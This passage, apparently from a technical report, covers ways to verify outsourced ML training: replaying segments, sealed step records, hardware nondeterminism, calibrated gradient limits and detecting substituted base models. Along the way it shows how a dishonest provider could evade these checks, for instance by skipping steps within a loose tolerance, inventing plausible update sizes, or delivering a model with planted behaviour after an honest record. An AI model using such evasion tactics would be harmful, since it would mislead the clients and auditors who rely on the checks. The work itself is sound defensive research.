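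The verifier sets a tolerance by replaying segments of its own training. It rejects the run if the largest of the ten errors reaches that tolerance.

Suppose a network has two weights that start at 0.500 and −0.200, and the replay ends at 0.530 and −0.240, a distance of 0.05 from the start. If the provider recorded 0.531 and −0.240, the record differs from the replay by 0.001, so the error is 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. If the provider did no training and recorded the starting weights again, the difference is the full 0.05 and the error is 1. If the provider invented a movement of the right size in an unrelated direction and recorded 0.540 and −0.170, the error is 1.41.

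Dividing by the movement puts all segments on the same scale. Weights usually move less late in a run, so an absolute limit that works for the early segments could be too loose for the late ones.

### How many dishonest runs got through

Nguyen and colleagues used the same three types of network and the same forms of cheating as in their tests of the statistical judge, with a total of 1,620 runs. With the spot-check added, the F1 scores were 0.966 for the fully connected network, 0.906 for the image classifier and 0.976 for the autoencoder. The best F1 score for the statistics alone was 0.609.

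The spot-check made nearly all the correct decisions. Alone, it matched the full system on the fully connected network and the autoencoder. It scored slightly higher on the image classifier, at 0.922, because the statistical judge had wrongly rejected some honest runs. The spot-check rejected about 3% of the honest runs of the image classifier and none of the honest runs of the other networks.

It caught every run with flipped gradient signs or corrupted examples, because these forms of cheating affect every step. Even when only 10% of the examples were corrupt, a batch of 128 contained about 13 of them. Any segment the verifier drew was therefore wrong, and a single replay would have been enough to detect the cheating.

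Fabricated records were harder to detect because part of each run was genuine. As before, the forger stopped training early and recorded its last real checkpoint again for every skipped step. The detection formula gives an upper limit on how often such a run should escape ten random checks. Nguyen and colleagues compared this limit with the results of 45 fabricated runs for each type of network and each share of skipped steps.

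| Share of the run fabricated | Predicted ceiling on runs that pass | Runs that passed, by type of network |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% is for the image classifier, where 22 of 45 runs passed. In 21 of those 22, none of the ten draws landed on a fabricated segment. With 83 segments in the run, this should have happened in 30% of runs. The probability of it happening in 21 or more of the 45 is about 1.4%, which is unusual but not alarming with three types of network and three shares.

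Replaying ten segments would almost always catch a provider who skips half the work, but would miss one who skips a tenth about a third of the time. Catching 95% of providers who skip a tenth would require replaying 29 segments, which would take one to four seconds for these small networks.

For networks with about 300,000 weights, replaying ten segments took 0.38 seconds for the fully connected network (1.5% of the 24.8 seconds needed to retrain it), 0.88 seconds for the image classifier (13% of 7.0) and 0.34 seconds for the autoencoder (5% of 6.2). These percentages are close to the shares of the steps that the verifier recomputed, so replaying ten segments takes a smaller share of the training time as runs get longer. A client who used only the spot-check would need just enough honest training to set the tolerance, not the statistical judge's full reference run.

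Nguyen and colleagues tested only a simple forger in these experiments, not one who designs a record to pass replay. The largest network had about 500,000 weights, and the language models that companies fine-tune have thousands of times more.

### The segment that was only partly computed

In the 22nd run that got through, the verifier did draw a bad segment. The provider had stopped training after 35 of the segment's 50 steps and recorded the state at that point as the segment's end. The error was 0.58, below the verifier's tolerance of 0.65 in that case, so the segment passed.

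Nguyen and colleagues measured an error of 0.58 when 15 of 50 training steps were left out. If the weights had moved in a straight line, the error would have been 15/50, or 0.30. It was larger because training steps partly cancel out. If their directions were independent, the distance covered would grow with the square root of the number of steps, and the error would be √(15/50), or 0.55, which is close to the measured value.

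By the same reasoning, a provider could leave out a share of the steps roughly equal to the square of the tolerance without failing the check. That is 42% of the segment at a tolerance of 0.65, and 0.25%, or less than one step in 50, at a tolerance of 0.05. Tolerances for the image classifier ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's own training run, because the GPU operations it used do not repeat exactly.

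This is a serious weakness for a client worried about skipped work. With a loose tolerance, a provider could skip some steps in every segment and all of the segments would pass, so checking more of them would not help. With a tight tolerance, every segment would fail, making the provider very easy to catch.

Su and colleagues tested a tight check in which the verifier replays a segment, computes the gradient on the same batch at both the replayed and the recorded weights, and compares the two. For each of four models, including the language model Qwen3-4B, they recorded segments in sets of 1,000 and altered 200 in each set, using the shortcuts described earlier. The check rejected every altered segment and no honest one. When they replayed single steps, a missing micro-batch produced gradient differences that were on average more than 1,000 times the allowed size.

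### Replaying fine-tuning steps from a sealed record

ReplayAudit, which Xia and colleagues published in November 2026, applies replay to LoRA fine-tuning of large language models. LoRA reduces storage because training changes only the small matrices it adds to the model. A complete checkpoint for a model with 7 billion weights took up 61 megabytes, so the provider could save one every five steps.

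For every step, the provider also writes a short record. It contains fingerprints of the batch and of the complete training state before and after the step, along with the loss, the size of the weight update and the learning rate. Each record includes the fingerprint of the previous one, and the last one also includes the fingerprint of the final weights. The provider seals the records when training ends.

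The reported loss and update size guide the sample, as described earlier. For each of these two signals, the verifier computes how far a step is from the middle of the run:

score = |value − median| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

The signal for the loss is its change since the previous step. The verifier adds the two scores and flags the 15% of steps with the highest totals, which get most of the checks.

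The scores do not affect the verdict, because an honest run may produce an odd loss and a provider may invent a normal-looking one. To check a step, the verifier loads the nearest earlier checkpoint and repeats every step from there. At each step, it compares the state and the reported numbers with the sealed record, and it rejects the run if anything differs. It also rejects the run if the provider fails to hand over a file the verifier needs.

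This comparison allows no tolerance, so it lacks the gap that let SciCheck's partly computed segment pass. However, the verifier needs the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider, and both must use settings that make the arithmetic repeat exactly. In separate runs on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 replayed steps matched to the last bit. The settings and record-keeping slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight model by 13 to 50%, depending on the length of the texts.

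Xia and colleagues demonstrated an audit on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model they fine-tuned for 100 steps. They planted a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The verifier drew ten steps at random, including steps 35 and 51. It accepted the first seven and stopped at step 35, where the recorded update size was zero but the replay produced 0.085. The verifier also rejected steps 19 and 51 when the researchers checked them directly. The random audit took about 145 seconds, including loading the model, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

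### Why the signals missed skipped updates

To test whether the signals point to the right steps, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight model six more times, for 200 steps each. In three runs they multiplied the learning rate by four at five steps in each, and in the other three they skipped the weight update at five steps in each. The signals flagged 9 of the 15 steps with the wrong learning rate but only 1 of the 15 skipped updates. Flagging 15% of the steps at random would have caught about two of each 15.

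With ten checks, the chance of picking at least one step with the wrong learning rate was 64%, compared with 23% for a plain random sample. The chance of picking at least one skipped update was 5% in two of the runs and 30% in the other.

The learning-rate schedule is a likely reason the skipped update did not stand out, even though its size is exactly zero. In these runs the learning rate fell along a curve from its highest value to zero. Suppose the size of the updates falls with it, from 0.12 to almost nothing. The median size is then 0.06, and the median distance from it is about 0.042. A skipped update scores 0.06 / (1.4826 × 0.042), or about 0.95, and so do honest updates at the very beginning and end of the run. Ordinary swings in the loss from batch to batch often add more than that to a step's total. By contrast, an update halfway through the run with four times the normal learning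 rate has a size of 0.24 and scores about 2.9.

Late in training, honest updates are close to zero in size, so a skipped update, whose size is exactly zero, differs little from them, while an oversized update can be many times too large. Dividing each update by its scheduled learning rate before scoring it would probably make skipped updates easier to detect.

The experiment also assumed that a provider who skipped an update would truthfully report its size as zero, but a provider trying to hide the skip would report a more plausible value. Xia and colleagues simulated this by replacing the reports for the altered steps with smooth values. The signals then flagged none of those steps, and the verifier needed 92 checks for a 90% chance of picking an altered step, compared with 74 for a plain random sample. The verifier can detect a false report only by replaying the step.

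Signals from the weights are therefore reasonably good at revealing disturbances that push the weights unusually far, such as a wrong learning rate or a jump between two logs. They are poor at revealing missing work, because it moves the weights less and the provider can hide it with an invented number. A client who mainly wants to know whether all the epochs took place would do better to pick the segments to re-run entirely at random.

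### What the signals did to the cost of an audit

Xia and colleagues also measured how long an audit takes with and without the signals, using the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B and runs of 100 steps. For each form of tampering, they worked out how many checks gave at least a 90% chance of picking an altered step. They then timed audits with that many checks on an honest run.

| Tampering | Altered steps flagged | Checks, plain random sample | Checks, with signals | Median time, plain | Median time, with signals | Change |
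|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate × 4 at 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | 265 s | 135 s | −49% |
| Learning rate × 4 at 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | 189 s | 63 s | −67% |
| 5 skipped updates | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | 265 s | 365 s | +38% |

When the signals flagged none of the altered steps, the checks on flagged steps found no alterations, and the verifier needed extra checks to make up for them. A real client could not choose the number of checks this way, because it would need to know in advance how many steps the provider had altered and how many of those the signals would flag.

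The time also fell by a smaller proportion than the number of checks. In the first row, the number of checks fell by two thirds, but the time fell by only half. To reach a chosen step, the verifier has to replay everything since the last checkpoint. Sometimes it also has to replay the previous segment to confirm the loss it is comparing with. When Xia and colleagues checked all 100 steps of a run, their program replayed 395 steps because it treated each check separately.

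At about four replayed steps per check, the plain sample of 37 checks replays close to 150 steps, while replaying the whole run once would take only 100. The savings of 49% and 67% are therefore relative to an inefficient audit of a very short run. In a run of many thousands of steps, the same number of checks would cover a small part of the training, and replaying fewer steps would be a useful saving. On the 7-billion-weight model, replaying a step took about 3.6 seconds and loading a checkpoint took 0.1 seconds.

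### Tying the segments to the delivered model

The client also needs to know that the replayed segments belong to the run that produced its model. Proof-of-Learning establishes this by logging a single sequence of checkpoints that ends at the finished model, so each checkpoint is both the end of one segment and the start of the next. SciCheck saves a separate start and end for every segment, and its protocol does not require the end of one segment to match the start of the next, which leaves the gap described earlier.

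A provider who has already paid for the full run has little financial reason to deliver a different model. The gap is more useful to a saboteur, who could train a model honestly for the record and deliver a copy with planted behaviour. Every replay would pass, no matter how many segments the client checked.

Su and colleagues close the gap by going back to a single sequence of training states, which the provider commits to in order. Each segment runs from one state to the next, so segment 7 runs from state 7 to state 8. Neighbouring segments share a state, so they cannot mismatch, and in the example job of 60 segments the provider stores 61 states instead of 120. Before drawing any segments, the verifier checks that the first state matches the agreed base model, that the last matches the delivered model, and that the two models have the same values for all the weights that should stay fixed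 under the contract.

The list includes the optimizer state as well as the weights. Otherwise, a provider could choose the optimizer state at the start of each segment and gain some control over where the segment ends. The verifier also compares the optimizer state after a replay, but Su and colleagues leave attacks aimed directly at that state out of scope.

With linked segments, a provider who wants to pass off a different model has to include at least one false transition in the record, but the verifier may not find it. Replaying three random segments out of 60 would include a single false one 5% of the time. Proof-of-Learning's rule of replaying the largest updates helps here, because a jump between two unrelated runs is far larger than an ordinary update. A verifier could choose most segments at random to look for skipped work, then add the one or two with the largest weight changes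 to look for a join between runs. A join between two fine-tuning runs from the same base model would probably be harder to spot.

Su and colleagues also estimated how much computing verification would add to a run of one million steps that trains about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. If the run is split into 500 segments of 2,000 steps, a committee of five verifiers replays 25 of them, which adds 14.3% to the computing needed for training alone. Replaying 25 random segments would have about a 93% chance of catching a provider who faked a tenth of the 500. With single-step segments, checking the same 5% of the run would raise the total computing to 16.5 times that of training alone, mostly because of loading and authenticating so many states.

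In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) aim to have every step checked. They trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights and published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a tool that replays any step. The record of the whole run ends in a single hash. No single auditor with ordinary hardware could repeat the run, so many independent auditors each certify individual steps. If together they cover every step, they would catch even one altered step, which checking only a sample could miss.

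One obstacle was that the original training ran on many GPUs, while an auditor may have only one. Training software usually divides the data in a way that depends on the number of GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues instead fix one numbered sequence of text pieces for the whole run, then divide it among the GPUs. Piece 13 goes to GPU 5 if there are eight GPUs and to GPU 1 if there are four, but it belongs to the same training step either way. An auditor with one machine can therefore rebuild the exact batch.

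This approach suits a public model better than a client's private job. The auditors need to see the training data, and checking every step takes at least as much computing in total as the training did. Each auditor's machine must also reproduce the original numbers to the last bit, which ordinary training software doesn't do across different types of hardware.

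## How much two honest runs of the same steps differ

A verifier who replays an honest provider's steps on a different type of GPU will usually end up with slightly different weights, even with the same data, settings and random seed. The verifier can either make both machines compute identical numbers, or measure how much the weights from honest runs differ and use that to set the largest difference it will accept.

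### Why the same sum can have two answers

Training uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so the computer rounds the result of nearly every addition and multiplication. In the 16-bit format FP16, the largest number is 65,504, and the numbers just below it are 32 apart. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses the sum of 65,504, −65,504 and 1 to show that the order of addition can change the result. Adding the first two gives 0, and adding the 1 gives 1. Adding the last two first should give −65,503, but FP16 has no such number, so the computer rounds the result to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

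Matrix multiplication, the main work of training, consists of a huge number of such sums. A GPU splits them among thousands of parallel threads and combines the partial results in a way that depends on its design. Badash and colleagues fed specially chosen numbers to NVIDIA GPUs and worked out how their matrix units add. The units in the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, add the running total and the first eight products, then the other eight. Those in the later Hopper generation add all 16 products at once and keep 25 binary digits while adding, instead of 24.

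Donaghy and colleagues list several causes besides the order of addition that they had to deal with when training OPEN-1B. Some machines compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed also produces different random numbers on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, which changes any step that uses randomness.

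Many jobs use mixed precision, which combines fast 16-bit arithmetic with more accurate 32-bit arithmetic. Rounding 32-bit results to 16 bits usually hides a tiny difference between them, but it can magnify one. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, add 10.02, 13.1628132 and 0.2 in two orders. The 32-bit sums, both about 23.3828, differ only in their last binary digits. But they lie almost exactly halfway between two neighbouring 16-bit numbers, 23.375 and 23.391, so one rounds down and the other rounds up, which makes the difference thousands of times larger.

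### How the differences grow

Each step adds new rounding errors and also passes on the old ones, because the slopes depend on the weights. Suppose two machines hold values of one weight that differ by e, and that the slope rises by h for every unit the weight increases. The slopes on the two machines then differ by h × e, and after the next step

new difference = (1 − ηh) × e + new rounding error

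where η is the learning rate. If h is positive, the step shrinks the old difference. If h is negative, the difference grows. With η = 0.001 and h = −10 it grows by 1% per step, so it is 1.6 times as large after 50 steps and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000. In a real network h changes constantly and every weight affects the others, so growth is less regular. Srivastava and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 and the language model GPT-2 on three types of NVIDIA GPU, and the weights drifted further apart throughout training.

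### Why a tolerance is hard to set

SciCheck's tolerance for a convolutional image classifier varied between 0.05 and 0.84. Nguyen and colleagues set it at ten times the largest error in the verifier's replays of its own run, so that largest error must have ranged from 0.005 to 0.084.

By the square rule from the previous section, a provider could skip about 71% of the steps in every segment at the loosest of these tolerances and almost none at the tightest, so a client's protection would depend mostly on how noisy the verifier's own run was. Setting the tolerance at twice the largest error instead of ten times would reduce the loosest one to 0.17, at which a provider could skip about 3% of the steps. But the spot-check rejected about 3% of honest runs even with the tenfold margin, and a smaller margin would reject more.

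With a higher tolerance, the verifier rejects fewer honest runs but accepts more cheating ones. To reduce both errors, it needs less variation between honest runs, or a measurement that better separates cheating from that variation.

### Exact replay on matching hardware

The repeatable settings that Xia and colleagues used in ReplayAudit remove all the noise if the verifier has the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider. The provider has to train with these settings from the start, and they slow training by an amount that depends on the model's size and the length of the texts in tokens.

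| Text length | Extra time per step, 1.5-billion-weight model | Extra time per step, 7-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 17% | 13% |
| 1,024 tokens | 37% | 25% |
| 2,048 tokens | 77% | 50% |

Fingerprinting the training state and writing the records added less than 1% on top. The settings changed the accuracy of the two models, which have 7 and 8 billion weights, by at most about 0.01 percentage points.

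A client may not have access to the provider's type of GPU. Hawkeye may eventually help, because it reproduces an NVIDIA GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. The verifier needs to know only which GPU the provider used, and the provider doesn't have to change its matrix code or accept any slowdown. All 100,000 random test multiplications matched exactly. Badash and colleagues have not yet extended this to a whole training step, which includes other operations too. Their program is also slow, though this matters less if the verifier recomputes only a few segments.

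### Recording how the provider rounded

Srivastava and colleagues let the provider and verifier use different GPUs. The provider computes in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds each layer's results to 32 bits. Hardware differences mostly affect the last digits of the 64-bit numbers, so rounding usually removes them. The rounded results still differ when the two machines' original results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

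Suppose both machines round to two decimal places. The provider's GPU computes 0.12499 and rounds down to 0.12, while the verifier's computes 0.12501 and would round up to 0.13. If the provider logs that it rounded down, the verifier can round down too and get 0.12.

However, the verifier shouldn't always follow the log. If the provider has 0.12001 and rounds down to 0.12, and the verifier has 0.11999, following "down" would give 0.11. The provider therefore logs a direction only when its result is far enough from the rounded value, and otherwise logs "ignore".

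Training runs on all pairs of the three GPU types produced identical weights with the logs, but not with rounding alone. In the prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the provider and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier. The compressed log took up 20 megabytes per step for a GPT-2 with 117 million weights and 96 megabytes for ResNet-50. At the GPT-2 rate, the 3,000-step example job would need 60 gigabytes. The verifier used almost none of the log, since it had to correct at most about 25 values per step. But the provider can't know in advance which values those will be, because that depends on the verifier's GPU.

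Later work found further drawbacks. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) object that hardware differences may not stay small enough for the rounding to remove. They add that the method needs more precise arithmetic than the client's chosen format, so the provider loses much of the benefit of low-precision training. Su and colleagues estimated that, for fine-tuning a small part of Qwen3-4B, the logs would require about 1,149 times as much storage as their own method, because the provider has to log the computation through the whole model even if training changes only a small part of it.

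### Fixing the order of every addition

Arun and colleagues instead rewrote the operations in a library called RepOps. When two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices are multiplied, each of the million results is a sum of 1,000 products. RepOps computes different results in parallel but adds the products within each one in a fixed order, so every GPU that follows the same rounding standard gets the same answer. The provider has to run all its training through the library, and the verifier has to use it too.

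The extra time, compared with standard software at the same 32-bit precision, was as follows.

| Job | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT, 66 million weights | T4, 16 GB | 258% |
| Training DistilBERT, 66 million weights | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Training a Llama model with 1 billion weights | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| Training a Llama model with 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
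| LoRA fine-tuning of a Llama model with 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

The fixed order slows computation less for large matrices, because they leave enough parallel work to keep the GPU busy. This version of the library supported only 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU.

Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, have since removed both limits. Their version gives identical results on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. It also fixes the order in which a group of GPUs adds up its gradients, so that a single machine can repeat the additions one after another. With eight GPUs, their 16-bit version was 12 times slower than optimised standard software. They trained OPEN-1B with a faster version that does much of its arithmetic on 8-bit integers, but that version was still 6.8 times slower on eight GPUs and 5.2 times slower on 48.

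These slowdowns are much larger than the 67% that Arun and colleagues measured on the A100, probably because the baseline is faster. Standard software gets much of its speed in 16-bit training from the GPU's dedicated matrix units, which it can't use in the same way for 32-bit arithmetic. A client worried about paying for twice the work it gets would gain nothing from a method that makes every honest job cost five times as much.

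### Settling a dispute between two providers

Exact arithmetic also lets a client with very little computing power settle a dispute. In Verde, the client gives the same job to two providers. If their final fingerprints match, the client accepts the model. If they differ, a referee, who may be the client, narrows the disagreement down:

1. Each provider sends fingerprints of its checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair that differs.
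2. Both providers rerun the stretch before that checkpoint and send fingerprints at shorter intervals, until the referee has found the first step on which they disagree.
3. For that step, each provider lists fingerprints of the inputs and outputs of every operation. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ.
4. If both providers started that operation from the same inputs, the referee recomputes it and sees whose output is right.

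In the 3,000-step example job, the providers might save 30 checkpoints, 100 steps apart. If checkpoint 17 matches and checkpoint 18 doesn't, they rerun steps 1,701 to 1,800, or 3.3% of the job. The referee recomputes at most one matrix multiplication, which Arun and colleagues estimate takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Without exact arithmetic, two honest providers on different GPUs would disagree at the first step, and the referee would wrongly blame one of them. The client gets the right model if the arithmetic is exact and at least one provider is honest. If both cheat in the same way, perhaps because they secretly share a data centre, their fingerprints match and the referee doesn't check the run.

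The client also pays for two full runs. At the slowdown measured for the 1-billion-weight model on the A100, they cost about 3.3 times as much as one ordinary run, far more than replaying a few random segments would. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes Verde and RepOps as already in use in Judge, where they let outsiders verify evaluations for a prediction market, a different workload from training.

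### Comparing gradients instead of weights

OVIG, by Su and colleagues, measures the honest noise without changing the provider's arithmetic. The provider trains on its usual hardware and software, and only has to save its training states and commit to them. As in the previous section, the verifier replays a segment and compares the gradients on one batch at the replayed and the recorded weights. It computes the difference between the two gradients at every entry and takes 23 percentiles of these differences, from the 1st to the 100th. It rejects the segment if any percentile exceeds its limit.

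If x′ and x* are the two values of one gradient entry, the verifier looks at both

absolute difference = |x′ − x*|

relative difference = |x′ − x*| / (max(|x′|, |x*|) + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Each kind of difference has its own 23 limits.

Su and colleagues compare gradients because equal changes in two weights can have very different effects on the loss. A small change in a weight changes its gradient by about h times as much, where h is the curvature of the loss, as in the growth formula above. Suppose two weights are both off by 0.001, and h is 100 for one and 0.01 for the other. The errors look the same in a comparison of weights, but the gradients are off by 0.1 and 0.00001. Comparing gradients therefore reveals errors in the weights that affect the loss most. Su and colleagues also argue that deviations are harder to see in the weights because the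 training rule scales gradients down before applying them. This argument is weaker, because the scaling also shrinks the differences between honest runs.

Percentile limits can catch changes that a limit on total distance would miss. Suppose a gradient has four entries, and honest machines differ by up to 5 units on each. The straight-line distance between two honest gradients can then reach √(4 × 5²) = 10. A dishonest record that is off by 10 units on one entry and exact on the others has the same distance. A check that allows distances up to 10 would therefore accept it, but a limit of 5 at the 100th percentile would reject it.

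### Calibrating the limits

A calibrator whom the client trusts first trains honestly for a few segments and replays each one on several types of GPU. Su and colleagues used nine NVIDIA types and one from AMD. For each gradient entry, the calibrator records the largest difference on any GPU in any segment. The limits are the percentiles of these largest differences, multiplied by 3 as a safety margin.

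A short calibration is enough because differences between honest runs are usually largest early in training. Su and colleagues calibrated on the first 100 steps of runs with two language models, an image classifier and an image generator, then checked the next 3,000 steps one at a time. Without the safety margin, the false rejection rate was at most 0.43%. Computing the percentiles for all 24.9 million entries took 7.3 seconds, while a random sample of 200,000 took 0.035 seconds and gave nearly the same limits.

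They also calibrated on one kind of job and tested on another, this time with the safety margin. Changing the verifier's GPU caused no false rejections in 1,000 segments per combination, and changing the fine-tuned layers or the maximum text length caused at most one. Changing the dataset mattered more, as limits calibrated on mathematics problems rejected 1.1% of honest segments from a set of general instructions, though the reverse caused no rejections.

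At the average rate across these tests, 0.055% per segment, an honest provider has about a 1.4% chance of failing an audit that checks 25 segments. At 1.1% per segment, the chance would be 24%. A client should therefore calibrate on data similar to its own.

The tests with changed settings used plain gradient descent without momentum, but honest runs could well differ more with AdamW. AdamW divides each weight's update by the typical size of its slope, so early in training it can move a weight by nearly the full learning rate even if the slope is tiny. If rounding flips the sign of a tiny slope, two honest machines could move that weight in opposite directions. Limits calibrated with plain gradient descent therefore might not be safe to reuse with AdamW.

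### What the gradient check catches

Every shortcut that Su and colleagues tried pushed the gradient differences far past the limits. The ranges below show the size of the excess for single-step segments across the four models. Each value is averaged over the altered segments and the percentiles.

| Shortcut or alteration | Average size of the differences, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|
| Computing 9 of 10 micro-batches | 1,300 to 180,000 |
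| Reusing an old gradient | 8,000 to 2.4 million |
| 16-bit arithmetic in place of 32-bit | 2,200 to 22,000 |
| Changing a small part of the input data | 700 to 12,000 |

They repeated the test with segments of 100 to 4,000 steps. The check again rejected every altered segment and accepted every honest one, which suggests that limits loose enough for honest 2,000-step segments are still tight enough to catch these shortcuts.

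For a harder test, they acted as a provider who knows the limits and tries to change the model's answers on chosen inputs while staying within those limits. They compared the gradient check with one that limits the straight-line distance between the replayed and recorded weights. The figures below are the share of chosen answers that the provider changed.

| Steps per segment | Weight distance, Qwen3-4B | Weight distance, BERT-large (language model) | Weight distance, ResNet-152 (image classifier) | Gradient check, all three |
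|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% | 0% |

### What the checks cost, and the deposit

Long segments make the scheme practical. For the million-step run on Qwen3-4B, saving every state would take 90.6 tebibytes, while saving one every 2,000 steps takes 46.5 gibibytes. With 2,000-step segments and 5% of the run checked, verification adds the 14.3% mentioned earlier.

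The 14.3% overhead depends on how fast the replays run. Five verifiers who each replay 5% of the steps together run a quarter as many steps as the training did, so a replayed step must have taken little more than half as long as a training step. If replays ran at training speed, the overhead would be about 25%, or about 5% if the client did the checking alone.

The 14.3% also doesn't include calibration. Replaying five segments of 2,000 steps on each of ten GPUs takes 100,000 steps, a tenth of the million-step run. For the 3,000-step example job, replaying five segments of 50 steps on each of ten GPUs would take 2,500 steps, nearly as many as the job itself, so calibration is worthwhile only if the client can reuse the limits for other jobs.

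Su and colleagues add a financial penalty. The provider puts down a deposit, and if any checked segment fails, it loses both the payment and some or all of the deposit. Suppose cheating saves the provider S, the payment is R, the penalty is L and the chance of detection is p. Leaving out false rejections and any other benefit from cheating, honesty pays better when

p × (R + L) > S

If cheating saves $24 and the chance of detection is 5%, the payment and penalty together must exceed $480 to deter it. For their million-step run, Su and colleagues calculated a deposit of $493 with 5% of the segments checked and $2,436 with 1% checked. Both figures are about $24 divided by the share checked, plus the verifiers' fee, which matches the case where the provider falsifies only one segment. A provider who skips a third of the run is almost certain to fail the check, so withholding the payment is enough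 of a penalty.

### When to remove the differences and when to measure them

Xia and colleagues reject tolerances because a provider could make many small changes within the permitted error that add up. Su and colleagues reply that exact arithmetic is hard to impose on fast training software running on different GPUs, and that their own limits allow too little error to be useful to a cheating provider. Their experiments support the second point for skipped work. Even the least conspicuous change they tested exceeded the limits by a factor of about 700 on average, so a provider can't save a worthwhile amount of work by staying just within them.

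It is less clear whether the limits prevent sabotage. They stopped the attacks that Su and colleagues tried, but Su and colleagues concede that the limits are based on experiments, not a proof. Exact replay, by contrast, allows no difference in the steps the verifier checks.

Evidence from exact replay is also easier to use in a dispute, because anyone with the right hardware or software can rerun the disputed step and see whether the numbers match. With measured limits, both sides first have to accept the calibration, and the provider can argue that its GPU, data or optimizer was not covered.

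Exact arithmetic slows down every step of every job, including jobs nobody checks, so the client will probably pay a higher price. Measured limits require little more than storage from the provider, but someone has to calibrate them for each kind of job.

If the client or its delegate can rent the provider's type of GPU, exact replay with repeatable settings is the simplest choice, especially for fine-tuning on short texts, where it slows training by 13 to 17%. If the verifier has different GPUs and the provider trains a large model in 16-bit arithmetic, measured limits on the gradients add much less overhead than current reproducible software. A client who orders one small job on unusual data has little reason to pay for calibration and would do better to ask for repeatable settings.

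## Detecting a substituted smaller or cheaper model

A provider could train a smaller network for the full three epochs and pass every replay, because a replay shows only that each checkpoint follows from the one before. *SafetyNets*, a 2017 paper on outsourced neural networks, warned that a lazy cloud provider might run a simpler model to save computation, though it dealt with a trained model's outputs, not with training.

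How much the provider saves depends on the substitute. A network with half as many layers takes roughly half the computation per step. A weaker checkpoint of the same shape takes as much computation as the agreed one, so the provider gains only if the weaker weights are cheaper to license or easier to obtain.

### What the weight record shows

A smaller network is the easiest substitution to detect. If the agreed model has matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and the record has matrices of 2,048 by 2,048, the verifier can reject the run before comparing any values, as Jin and colleagues point out. A verifier who sees only summary statistics may miss the difference. SciCheck's record includes one gradient size per layer, so a network with fewer layers gives a shorter record, but one with narrower layers does not.

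If the provider starts from a weaker checkpoint of the right shape, the weights change at a normal rate and every replay matches. Only the first checkpoint is wrong, and comparing its fingerprint with that of the agreed base model reveals the substitution without any sampling.

A provider who swaps in another model partway through training leaves a jump in the weights. *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress* (2020) found that the paths of different training runs are very unlikely to cross, and that grouping checkpoints by the distance between them fully recovered which ones belonged together. A switch to an unrelated model should therefore stand out. But as with any join between two runs, only the segment containing the switch is false, so a small random sample of segments will probably miss it.

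Jin and colleagues make a substitution more likely to be caught by sampling slices of a few layers instead of the whole model. Replacing every layer makes all the slices at that point false. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, they calculate that checking a random 20% of the slices would catch the replacement 87.3% of the time with four-layer slices and 98.0% with two-layer slices. Replaying 20% of the whole-model segments would take about as much computing but catch it only about 20% of the time. They did not measure these rates in an experiment.

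A provider who returns the base model untouched has no weight changes to report, so the delivered model and every honestly reported checkpoint have the same fingerprint as the base model. The provider could change the fingerprint by adding a little random noise to the weights, but would then have to invent a record to explain the change, and a replay would show that the record is false.

### Fixing the model before training

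These checks work only if both sides agree on the model in advance. In ReplayAudit, the agreement lists the base model's name and version, a fingerprint of its weights, the LoRA settings and the training settings. Xia and colleagues put a fingerprint of the whole agreement into the record of every step. In Nguyen and colleagues' SciCheck, the description that the provider publishes before training includes the architecture. Liu and Sharma give the verifier a copy of the starting weights and optimizer state, and the first entry in the record must match it.

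*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) builds the starting weights into a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The verifier checks the proof against fingerprints of the starting weights and the data, and against a description of the training program that includes the number of epochs. A proof for a different base model would not match the fingerprint of the starting weights.

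Without such a proof, the provider could copy the agreed fingerprint into every record while training with other weights. A verifier that replays a segment must therefore load its own copy of the agreed model or check the provider's copy against the published fingerprint.

### Why the wrong base model fails in LoRA fine-tuning

In LoRA, the provider may deliver only the small added matrices, and its checkpoints may contain nothing else except the optimizer state and similar data. The record then has no copy of the base model. Each adapted weight matrix is

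W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

where W₀ is the frozen base matrix, B and A are the small matrices, r is their shared inner dimension and α is a scaling setting. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 8, then B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. A narrower base model would give matrices of the wrong size, but another base model of the same shape would give matrices that look right.

The base model still affects every update. Take a network with one base weight w₀ and one number each for B and A, with a scale of 1, so its output is (w₀ + b × a) × x. With half the squared error as the loss, the slope for b is

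((w₀ + b × a) × x − y) × x × a

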